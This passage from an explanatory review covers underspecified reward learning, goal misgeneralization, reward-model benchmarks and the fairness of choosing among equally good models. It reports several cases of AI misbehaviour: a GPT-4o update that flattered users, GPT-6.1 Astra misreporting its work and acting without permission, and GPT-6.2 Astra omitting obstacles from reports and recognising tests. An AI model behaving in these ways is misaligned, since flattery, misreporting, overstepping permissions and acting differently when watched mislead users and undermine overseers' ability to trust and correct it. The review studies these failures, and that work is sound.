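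The training method mattered less, except for Qwen. PPO brought all four combinations of base model and dataset to a similar balance between the information and kindness that a speaker wants to project, but DPO left Qwen favouring information much more. The design may understate such differences, because the researchers made only one pass through the data and used a PPO reward model trained on parts of both datasets.

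*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* reached a similar conclusion about cognitive biases by swapping instruction data between models. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose training data is public, on each other's instruction datasets as well as their own, then scored each resulting model on 32 biases. Grouping the models by pretrained model gave tighter clusters than grouping them by instruction data (clustering scores of 0.10 and 0.03). Both scores are low on a scale that runs up to 1, so the groups overlapped considerably. The same pattern appeared in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining data, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

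Some apparent effects of pretraining may come from supervised fine-tuning, the stage just after it. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through their later training and found that supervised fine-tuning generally sets a model's values and preference training rarely changes them. It also found that different preference-training algorithms can produce different values from the same comparisons. The choice of algorithm can therefore determine what the feedback leaves open, as the proofs about DPO and RLHF suggest.

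### Reward models that learn the wrong explanation

Comparing base models shows whether a reward model favours an answer such as "Freedom" or "Love", but no one can say which is right. In a simulated task with a known reward, researchers can check whether training finds the right explanation or a wrong one that fits about as well.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied three simulated robots: one moves its arm to a target, one feeds a patient with a spoon, and one scratches an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, a program that knew the true reward made about 52,000 comparisons. The researchers trained a small neural network on these comparisons to learn a reward, then trained a policy on that reward.

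| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on new comparisons | Success of the policy trained on it | Success of a policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy above the good one, so a failure of reinforcement learning can't explain the result. The program made its comparisons without error, so the true reward would have predicted all of them. Training produced rewards that were 2 to 7 percentage points less accurate, so it wasn't merely choosing between explanations that fit the comparisons equally well.

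In the reaching task, training favoured speed as the explanation for high reward. Fast-moving joints correlated slightly with high reward in the training examples, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. The policy then folded the robot's arm and spun it much faster than in any training example, which earned more learned reward than reaching the target could have. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds improved performance almost in proportion to the number removed.

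The feeding robot's reward model learned to use the spoon's position instead of its distance from the mouth. If a spoon 10 centimetres in front of the mouth has position 10, a spoon 10 centimetres behind it has position −10. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached from the front, where a smaller number always means a shorter distance. The network learned to give smaller numbers a higher reward, so the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help, because the spoon's position is relevant and the network had only learned the wrong relationship between position and reward.

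Hiding a relevant input hurt performance more. When the feeding robot's reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth even if the food fell off on the way, and its success rate dropped from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the missing information was needed only to learn the reward.

Errors in the comparisons also made the policies worse. Tien and colleagues simulated people who choose with some randomness, forget the early part of a clip, skip pairs in which both clips are bad, or give the wrong answer 10% of the time. With random choices and with skipped pairs, the learned rewards were at least as accurate on new comparisons as those learned from error-free judgements, but the policies trained on them performed far worse.

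Training failed on the scratching task even with more data, larger networks, perfect comparisons and no irrelevant inputs. A successful scratch requires the right contact point, enough movement since the last contact and limited force, all together. The network gave weight to the motion of two arm joints, and the policy waved the end of the arm in circles. Performance improved greatly once the researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred. They suspect that training favours correlations that involve a few variables and hold throughout an episode over rules that combine many variables. That would explain all three failures, but they didn't test it separately.

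### When chance decides between the explanations

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid worlds, each with a false explanation planted in it. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. In good examples, the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, so "the water is calm" predicts the comparisons almost as well as "the agent is at the goal". A reward model that learns to favour calm water will reward an agent for standing still anywhere.

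The reward model learned the false explanation only on some seeds. With ordinary preference learning, 6 of 25 runs failed, and the researchers attribute the differences in average performance between methods mainly to how often each method failed. Every run used the same kind of data, so chance determined which explanation the reward model learned.

The ordinary method improved slowly with more feedback. It had 300 comparisons in the simpler tasks, but some runs still failed with 900, and the results became consistent only with 1,500. A method that chose informative examples and sorted them into a full ranking was similarly consistent with 300 queries. It failed in 2 of 25 runs, though the difference from the ordinary method could be due to chance (p = 0.08). *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) also collects people's reasons for their choices,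 and the resulting reward models relied less on irrelevant features.

### "Go right" in place of "get the coin"

Even a perfect reward may not determine what a policy learns. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. They rewarded the agents correctly, with 10 points for collecting the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

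When the researchers placed the coin randomly, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. A later test, *CoinRun* (2023), found that the coin had little influence on the agent. A standard agent collected it in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent, and this small difference may only reflect the standard agent's better survival skills.

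The coin also sat next to a wall, so "go to the wall" was a rival explanation as well as "go right". Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable to test whether the agent was heading for it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept going right. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so the agent's actions and its reward estimates fit different explanations, although both were learned from the same experience.

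This behaviour was consistent across seeds, unlike the failures in the grid worlds of Chen and colleagues. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour goals that use simple features or provide more frequent signals of progress. Moving right is useful at nearly every moment of a level, while the coin appears only at the end. Their experiments fit this explanation but don't rule out others.

When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent became much more likely to pursue the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level led the agent to go after coins anywhere. It took more variety to change the agent's goal in a maze where it had to find cheese in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a growing region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location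 until the region was quite large, so training again favoured an explanation that no longer fitted perfectly, as it had with the robots.

In a second maze, the agent learned to find a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version and found a different explanation. A computer image stores yellow as a combination of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either channel alone. Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line and others the gem, even though only the seed differed between runs. On plain backgrounds, an agent's preference between red and green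 lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its apparent preference between colour and shape.

### Tendencies that nobody tested for

Training favours some candidates over others. Where feedback provides little information, reward models tend to keep the leanings of their base models, and networks trained from scratch tend to use simple cues common in the training examples. Someone who knows the base model and the data can therefore predict part of the outcome, but the details often become clear only after training. Tien and colleagues found the feeding robot's error by inspecting the trained reward, and a person watching the maze agent would naturally describe its behaviour in terms of colour and shape, which is partly wrong.

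A planted conflict also shows only which of the named explanations training favoured. No ordinary CoinRun level separates "go right" from "go to the wall", so the difference did not show until someone built a wall that the agent could pass through. Christian and colleagues followed only agency and communion through training, and they warn that other values may need more data before the base model's influence disappears. If feedback left 20 independent yes-or-no questions open, over a million patterns of behaviour would fit it, and an experiment that settled one question would still leave more than 500,000.

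A consistent result on one question also does not imply consistency on others. Llama models of many sizes share the leaning towards "Freedom", but in the refusal experiment by Chang, Kuo and colleagues, repeating pretraining on the same data changed which harmful prompts a model refused. Even a strong tendency can have exceptions. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, and exactly one became a skilled agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trains a single model cannot tell from that run alone whether it is the exception.

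## What developers report about choosing a model to release

Developers often train several versions of a model with different data, settings or random seeds, then pick one or combine them for release. Outsiders learn little about this step. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented model, notes that most successful models come with limited information about the data, code and recipes behind their later training.

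### Averaging several runs into one model

Some developers avoid choosing a single run by averaging the weights of several. Meta did this for Llama 3 at the reward model, supervised fine-tuning and DPO stages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers the averaging in one sentence, which mentions that the runs used different versions of the data or different training settings. It doesn't give the number of runs or their separate scores. Runs trained on different data aren't candidates in the strict sense, because they did not all fit the same feedback.

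The developers of PLaMo-100B, a Japanese language model, had several DPO models that differed in their data and settings. According to *PLaMo-100B* (2024), they merged two models "with distinct characteristics" by taking a midpoint between them, and the merged model had some of the strengths of both.

*Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model for businesses, also recommends averaging models to reduce the effects of chance. Merging equivalent runs that differ only in the random seed can make a model more robust. The merged model takes no more compute to run than one of its parts, whereas an ensemble has to run every member. Cohere mainly uses merging to combine expert models that separate teams trained for different skills.

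Averaging does not supply the missing feedback, however. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the two reward models scored C at −1 and 3. Their average is 1, the same as A's reward, so at β = 1 the resulting policy gives A and C 42% each and B 16%. No human judgement supports 42% for C, just as none supported the 9% and 84% that came from using each reward model separately. The result also depends on which runs are averaged, and two runs like reward model 1 with one like reward model 2 would lower C to 27%. (In a real network, averaging the weights only approximately averages the scores.) Adding more runs would reduce the effect of chance, but it would not remove a leaning that the runs inherit from a shared base model.

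### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of one release decision, explaining how an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, passed review. OpenAI rolled out the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. It made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

OpenAI reports that it tests many small changes to the training process separately, combines them into one updated model, and then evaluates that model for launch. The final decision is therefore whether to replace the current model with this candidate, not which of several finished models to release. The company makes most of its choices earlier, when it decides which changes to include. Ten optional changes could be combined in 1,024 ways, and OpenAI doesn't report how many combinations it trained.

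The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A modest change in how training signals are weighted can reverse which answer is preferred. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one unit higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer two units higher. With weights of 80% on the main signal and 20% on user ratings, the frank answer leads by 0.4. At 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. The developer has to set these weights, because comparing answers can't determine them.

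OpenAI's tests before launch gave mixed evidence. The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported flattery, and several were more concerned about tone and style. None of the launch tests measured flattery. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

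OpenAI gave the users' reaction more weight than the testers' doubts and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The A/B test was a weak check for flattery. It relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery would probably do well on the test.

By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It also changed its launch criteria so that deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems can now block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good. The company said it would add tests for flattery and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI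 acknowledged that no single default personality could suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

The old and new versions were trained on different reward signals, so they didn't fit the same feedback equally well. The case is closer to underspecification, because both a frank model and a flattering one would have passed OpenAI's launch tests. The only warning came from people who had used the model but couldn't say exactly what was wrong with it.

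### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results, shortly before the model's planned October launch. Zeff (2026) reported the decision for the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

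The bar for release was at least partly relative to the previous model. OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about seven weeks after the cancellation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews the safety findings OpenAI published with it. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. So a regression in candour didn't by itself rule out a release. GPT-6.2 Astra may have regressed less than the cancelled model, or OpenAI may have given the problem less weight. Outsiders would need both models' scores on the same test to tell which. OpenAI also found that the new model had become easier to jailbreak (trick into answering forbidden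 requests), so it adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses and then released it.

In both cases, the developer set the criteria and applied them itself. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards for models whose capabilities could cause severe harm, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

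Neither the cancellation nor the later release shows whether GPT-6.1 Astra was one of many possible results of the same training. Jain compared it with an earlier model of different ability, and a rerun with another seed might have passed or might have failed by more. A pass is also weaker evidence when the developer has made more attempts. If a faulty model has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck, a developer who trains and tests ten such models has a 65% chance that at least one will pass. Readers could not tell from that model's published score whether it was the first attempt or the tenth.

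Equal scores are even less informative when models recognise that they are being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore suggest OpenAI is losing ground, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

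### How well benchmarks predict the finished policy

Developers also have to choose a reward model, and they usually compare reward models by accuracy. A benchmark contains pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, and accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. Accuracy helps developers choose only if a more accurate reward model leads to a better policy.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) tested this by using reward models both to pick the best of several outputs from a fixed policy and to train a policy with PPO. Eight strong reward models had benchmark scores ranging from 55.5 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. The table gives correlations for RewardBench 2 and four other benchmarks, calculated from the eight models' published scores.

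| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-n results | Correlation with PPO results |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| RewardBench | 0.48 | −0.06 |
| RM-Bench | 0.33 | −0.29 |
| PPE, human preference | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.11 | −0.48 |

With only eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be unlikely by chance. Only one of the ten does, and ten independent correlations would have a 40% chance of including at least one that strong by luck. The negative correlations are therefore no evidence that accuracy does harm. The policies' scores are also so close that much of their ranking may be due to chance.

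Restricting the comparison to strong reward models tends to lower the correlations, and the benchmarks may still be good at screening out weak models. But for a developer choosing among the strong candidates left after that screening, the benchmarks were almost no help in predicting which would train the best policy.

Benchmark accuracy seems to predict best-of-n results somewhat better. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models that scored higher on its benchmark picked better answers from a 13-billion-parameter model's attempts at coding and mathematics problems. One likely reason is that the policy stays fixed in best-of-n, so it doesn't drift towards unfamiliar answers.

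Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give another reason, which applies even to a reward model that ranks every pair correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. They measure this spread by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across the policy's current answers. They prove that the time needed to raise the average true reward by a set amount grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

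Suppose a policy gives A and B 49.5% each and C 1%. B is the best answer and C the worst.

| | True reward | Accurate reward model | Inaccurate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.99 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | – | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | – | 0.04 | 0.99 |

Nearly all of the accurate model's range separates C from the other answers, although the policy hardly ever gives C. The model barely distinguishes A from B, which is the choice that matters here. If each answer has its own adjustable score and training follows the exact gradient, the true reward at first rises about 150 times faster under the inaccurate model. Longer training doesn't remove the difference when there is a penalty for leaving the reference policy. At β = 0.1, the best policy under the accurate model gives B 52% of the time, compared with almost 100% under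 the inaccurate one.

Razin and colleagues prove that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model trains it arbitrarily slowly, while another trains it much faster despite ranking at most 2/N of the pairs correctly, where N is the number of possible answers. A model has exactly that accuracy if it ranks the best answer first and all the others in reverse order. The proof assumes a separate parameter for every answer, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the general conclusion. In some of them, a learned reward trained a better policy than the true reward did because the learned reward had higher variance.

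The best reward model can also differ from one policy to another. If the policy in the example gave C half the time, the accurate model's variance would rise from 0.04 to almost 1, and the policy would quickly learn to avoid C. *RewardBench 2* likewise advises developers to consider both a reward model's score and how well the model matches the policy it will train. A public leaderboard that ranks reward models in isolation can't account for this match.

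Part of the problem is that accuracy ignores the gaps between scores, while the usual training loss for reward models takes them into account. If people chose B over A 73% of the time, as the true rewards imply under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that predicted only 50.2% would still rank the pair correctly, but its likelihood on that pair would be noticeably worse. Two reward models with equal accuracy may therefore not fit the feedback equally well.

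Some newer benchmarks evaluate more than which answer a reward model chooses. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before choosing. Accuracy alone only weakly predicted the quality of the trained policies, while a score that also covers the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality on HelpSteer3, one of the benchmarks in the study. This fits the robot experiments of Tien and colleagues, in which highly accurate reward models produced bad policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow the preferences of individual users, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with policy quality than those of other benchmarks. Both studies judge policies by their overall performance, and the GPT-4o update also did well on that kind of measure.

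## Arguments and surveys on whether the choice is arbitrary

When several models fit the feedback equally well, critics may call the release of any one of them arbitrary. They can mean that the model was chosen by chance, that nobody had a reason to favour it over the others, that the reason was unrelated to the feedback, or that nobody is accountable for the choice. The table applies each meaning to three factors that affect which model is released.

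| | Random seed | Base model | Developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did chance decide? | Yes | Mostly not, since some leanings recur across a whole model family | Only if the candidates' scores differ by less than the noise |
| Was there no reason to favour this option? | Yes | There is usually a reason for the base model, such as cost, but not for its leanings | There is a reason for the qualities tested, but not for the rest |
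| Was the reason unrelated to the feedback? | There was no reason | Yes | Often, because tests cover things that the comparisons left out |
| Does nobody answer for it? | Usually | Depends on whether the developer explains the choice | Partly, since the developer sets and applies the test |

A developer can have a reason for choosing a model without having a reason for everything the model does. A company may start from Llama because it is cheap to run, and get a reward model that prefers "freedom" to "love" as a by-product. Ganesh and colleagues call a choice intentional only if the developer makes it deliberately, to get an effect they understand. By this definition, taking a pretrained model because no other is available isn't intentional, even if the developer knows its effects.

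A reason for choosing one policy over another can be good even if it is unrelated to the feedback. If the comparisons don't settle how an assistant should report its own mistakes, a test of honesty is a better basis for the choice than a random seed.

### Picking between equals

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking in a 1977 paper. Under their definition, which Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when they take an option because they prefer it, and pick when they have no preference among the options, as with identical cans of soup. Picking can be rational, because a shopper who waited for a reason to prefer one can would end up buying none.

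*The Concept of Picking* concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. A developer who picks a seed can't defend the resulting model as better than the others, but can give evidence that the candidates were equal.

People can also adopt a rule for breaking ties. A review of Ullmann-Margalit's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a shopper who always takes the left-hand can. An onlooker might wrongly conclude that the shopper likes that can better. It is just as easy to misread a model, since an assistant's ranking of freedom above love is weak evidence that its developer ranks them the same way.

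This defence is hard to apply to models mainly because it assumes that the options are equal. The cans are the same in every way that matters to the shopper, but two models that fit the feedback equally well may still give different medical advice, and the person who receives it isn't indifferent between them. So the defence works best when the developer has looked for differences that matter and found none, or when looking would take more effort than the differences could justify.

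### One arbitrary decision and the same one everywhere

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, argued in 2022 that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. They call a decision arbitrary when it doesn't serve the decision-maker's own aims. A lender with a poor model loses money, but a rejected borrower has no right to a lender who pursues profit efficiently. A lender who discriminates or breaks a promise does wrong the borrower, but not because the decision was arbitrary.

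*Allocation Multiplicity*, which Creel co-wrote, argues that a model from the candidate set can't be arbitrary in this sense because it serves the decision-maker's purposes. That follows only if a good fit captures everything the decision-maker wants. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o even though the model had done well in the A/B test, so the test hadn't captured everything OpenAI wanted.

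Creel and Hellman argue that the moral problem begins when many decision-makers use the same system. Suppose ten qualified people each apply to 20 employers, and there are ten equally accurate models, each of which wrongly rejects a different one of them. If every employer uses the same model, one person gets 20 rejections and the other nine get none. If each employer picks a model at random, the total is still 20 wrongful rejections, but each person can expect two, and almost certainly nobody gets all 20. Creel and Hellman therefore recommend choosing randomly among good models. They object to shutting someone out of a whole field even when the choice of model isn't arbitrary, because serving every employer's aims might not justify that much harm.

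Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, disagree about the isolated case. They point out that US credit laws seem designed to guard against arbitrary decisions by private lenders even when the borrower can go elsewhere. This gives their view only limited support because, as they acknowledge, the laws require lenders to explain a refusal but to justify their method only when someone claims it disadvantages a protected group.

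Black and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three credit bureaus. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale took this as a sign that many of the assessments were arbitrary. But on Creel and Hellman's view, the variation can protect borrowers, because someone with a bad score at one bureau may have a better one at another.

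### A duty to explain and a chance to choose better

Black and colleagues use "arbitrary" for a choice that nobody considered, perhaps because nobody knew there was a choice. A deliberate lottery is random but not arbitrary. By this definition, a developer who leaves the seed at its default acts arbitrarily, while one who trains ten models and picks one by lottery does not, even if both release the same model. The distinction matters for accountability but doesn't change the answers users get.

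People used to think accuracy was enough to justify the choice of a model because they assumed that one model was the most accurate. When several models are equally accurate, a rejected applicant can ask why the lender didn't use one that would have accepted them. But the lender can also choose a model that is fairer, more robust or easier to explain without losing accuracy. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that organisations using algorithms in housing, employment and credit should have a duty to search for such models.

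Black, Raghavan and Barocas propose that developers write down and justify a "meta-rule", a list of conditions that any acceptable model must meet. Their example for loans requires over 95% accuracy, the use of recent banking activity only, and near-equal success in identifying good borrowers across demographic groups. If several models pass, the developer then has three options:

- A majority vote of the models suits a government, which has a special duty to be consistent.
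- Drawing a new model for each decision suits frequent, low-stakes choices. If 70% of the models predict that a user prefers credit card adverts and 30% predict car adverts, the user sees each kind that often.
- Drawing one model and keeping it suits private employers and lenders, because a vote could lead all of them to the same decisions.

Adding requirements to model selection doesn't remove the problem, however. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites findings that such requirements can't offset the flexibility of deep learning models, and that multiplicity is inevitable when data are finite. Black and colleagues expect several models to meet the requirements, so they add the vote and the lotteries. They also warn that greater accuracy may not help, because more complex models can be more accurate but also more sensitive to random choices in training, so their predictions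 may differ more.

Another objection is that someone has to write the rule. Definitions of fairness can conflict, so two careful developers could adopt different rules and release different models. Developers then have to choose among rules instead of models, although outsiders can at least examine the reasons for a written rule. Developers could also use their freedom to choose a worse model. Black and colleagues note that a developer could look for a model that avoids controversial inputs yet keeps the same unequal outcomes. The developer of an assistant could similarly favour a model with a preferred political leaning without scoring lower on the usual benchmarks.

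### Why the candidate set may offer too little choice

*Allocation Multiplicity* questions how much the candidate set can improve fairness when places are scarce. Suppose ten people compete for five places, six of them are qualified, and a model selects four qualified people and one unqualified person. There are 60 such selections (15 choices of four qualified people times four choices of one unqualified person), but two models in the candidate set produce at most two of them. With 25 qualified applicants for ten jobs, there are over 3.2 million equally good selections.

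Searching for more models has limited benefit. Researchers can sample only part of the set of equally good models, and decision-makers usually give places to the people with the best scores, which rules out most alternative selections. The data may also lead every good model to rate some qualified people as risky. In a case study of healthcare places, the sampled models missed many of the less discriminatory selections and kept rejecting the same people. Averaging the models didn't solve this, because the averaged model's selection wasn't representative of the equally good selections.

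This weakens the case for drawing a model at random. If all ten models in the hiring example reject the same applicant, a random draw won't help that person. Reward models built on the same base model can have the same problem, since changing the seed may not remove a tendency they share.

The count of equally good selections depends on who is qualified, which nobody knows when the places are allocated, so a decision-maker can't draw one of the 60 selections. The count is more useful for judging methods afterwards than for making the decision.

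### Using disagreement to improve the models

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) prove in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that if two predictors disagree substantially on many cases, new data can show that at least one is wrong and how to improve it. Two people who agree on the data therefore can't end up with equally accurate models that disagree widely and can't be improved.

Their procedure has four steps:

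1. Find the cases where the two predictions differ by more than a chosen amount ε. Separate those where model 1 predicts the higher probability from those where model 2 does.
2. Use fresh data to measure how often the outcome actually occurs in each group.
3. Find the model and group with the largest error, taking group size into account, and shift that model's predictions for the group by the size of the error.
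4. Repeat until the models differ by more than ε on less than a chosen share α of cases.

Suppose two models predict whether borrowers will repay, and they disagree about a fifth of applicants. Model 1 gives these applicants a 70% chance of repaying and model 2 gives them 30%. If half of them actually repay, both models are off by 20 points and equally accurate. Changing either prediction to 50% lowers that model's average squared error by 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008. Correcting the other model in the next round makes the two agree.

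The general proof works the same way. In each group, the models' average predictions differ by at least ε, so at least one must be off by ε/2 or more. If the models disagree on a share α of cases, the larger group contains at least α/2 of all cases. A correction there lowers one model's squared error by at least (α/2)(ε/2)² = αε²/8. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the process must end.

Roth and colleagues say predictive multiplicity persists in other studies because researchers restrict the type of model. The corrected model can be of a different type from the original. In the earlier example from Marx and colleagues, no straight line could classify all four corners of a square correctly. But if two lines each misclassify a different positive corner, the procedure corrects both errors, and both models then classify all 100 cases correctly.

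The amount of fresh data required doesn't depend on how complex the models are. Ignoring logarithms, it grows in proportion to 1/(α³ε²). If the models disagree by more than 10 points on about 10% of cases, that means roughly 100,000 observations, leaving out constants. Measuring the average outcome to the same precision in a single group that makes up about 10% of cases would take about 1,000.

Roth and colleagues guarantee that the models will agree for most people, but not that their predictions will be true. Outcomes alone can't distinguish a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain from one where rain is certain on a randomly chosen half of the days and impossible on the rest. For Kasey, an imagined person among the 1% on whom the models still disagree, they can promise only that such cases are rare enough for a decision-maker to send them to experts or use the more favourable prediction.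 *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension that makes the models agree on the best action as well, since predictions of 49% and 51% are close but can lead to opposite decisions.

For preferences, the two predictors would be reward models predicting which of two answers a person chooses. In the example with answers A, B and C, comparisons of A with C would show which reward model needs correcting. In one respect this is easier than predicting repayment, because a developer can show the same two answers to 100 people and directly measure the share who choose each, while a lender sees each borrower's future only once. But the guarantee covers only the kinds of cases sampled, so the developer would need fresh comparisons of the answers on which the reward models disagree, including any new kinds of answers that the trained policy produces.

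The corrected predictions could be circular, as group preferences sometimes are, and then no reward model would match them exactly. The developer would have to fit a new reward model to them, which restricts the type of model again and could bring the multiplicity back.

Even if two reward models agree fully, their predictions may not determine what an assistant should do. If people split evenly between two answers, both models can correctly predict 50%, but the developer still has to decide how often the assistant gives each answer.

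### What members of the public prefer

Philosophers and computer scientists had debated the fairness of multiplicity without asking the people whom the decisions affect. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, surveyed US adults through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting participants, and analysed 358 responses. Each participant considered one of eight uses of AI:

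- access to a preventive healthcare plan
- tumour detection
- job probation based on monitoring of employees
- tax audits
- airline seat upgrades
- rebooking passengers from an overfull flight
- early access to an app with discounts
- removal of fake or spam reviews

Participants rated the fairness of the system, learned that a second, equally good model disagreed with it on some cases, and rated it again. Their overall ratings didn't change significantly. On a scale from −3 to 3, ratings of whether the system would make good and fair decisions fell by an average of 0.12, while ratings of whether it was appropriate to use rose by 0.13. The difference between these small changes was statistically significant.

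The participants had much stronger views about what to do when the models disagree. They made eight choices, each between two randomly selected remedies, some of which carried a small extra cost. The six remedies were to ask a human expert, train a more complex model, keep the original model's decision, decide at random, always give the favourable outcome or always give the unfavourable one.

Participants chose the human expert 79.5% of the time when it was one of the two options, more than any other remedy. They chose a random decision 27.9% of the time, and the unfavourable default was the only other remedy about as unpopular. They also chose the more complex model more often than chance, but disliked keeping the original model's decision.

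The preference for a human expert was stronger when the stakes were high. In the cases about tumours, healthcare plans and job probation, extra cost did not significantly change people's choices. Over 80% of participants in each of these three cases had suggested human involvement before seeing the list of remedies. Random decisions had some support in the seat-upgrade case, where many participants suggested them unprompted.

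The task description may have favoured the human expert. Participants read that the AI system agreed with human experts most of the time, and that the second model did so equally often. This made expert judgement the standard for both models, so an expert was a natural choice when the models disagreed. The result shows what people want, but not whether experts would decide better or more consistently.

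The dislike of random decisions also does not refute Creel and Hellman. They recommend randomness mainly to prevent the same person from being rejected everywhere, whereas the survey asked about disagreements within a single system. Meyer and colleagues note that keeping an arbitrary model and deciding at random are mathematically much the same for someone who encounters a system only once. People still usually preferred to keep the model, perhaps because they value predictability or accountability.

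The survey has other limits. The scenarios were hypothetical, all the participants lived in the United States, and none of them learned that the models disagreed about their own case. Meyer and colleagues expect that learning this would have lowered the fairness ratings.

### From loans and hiring to assistants

A user who gets the less helpful of two reasonable answers from an assistant has a weaker complaint than someone who is denied a job or a loan. One user's good answer usually doesn't deprive another user of one, and a dissatisfied user can ask again or try a different assistant. The complaint is stronger when the answer concerns health or safety and the user can't easily tell that it is wrong.

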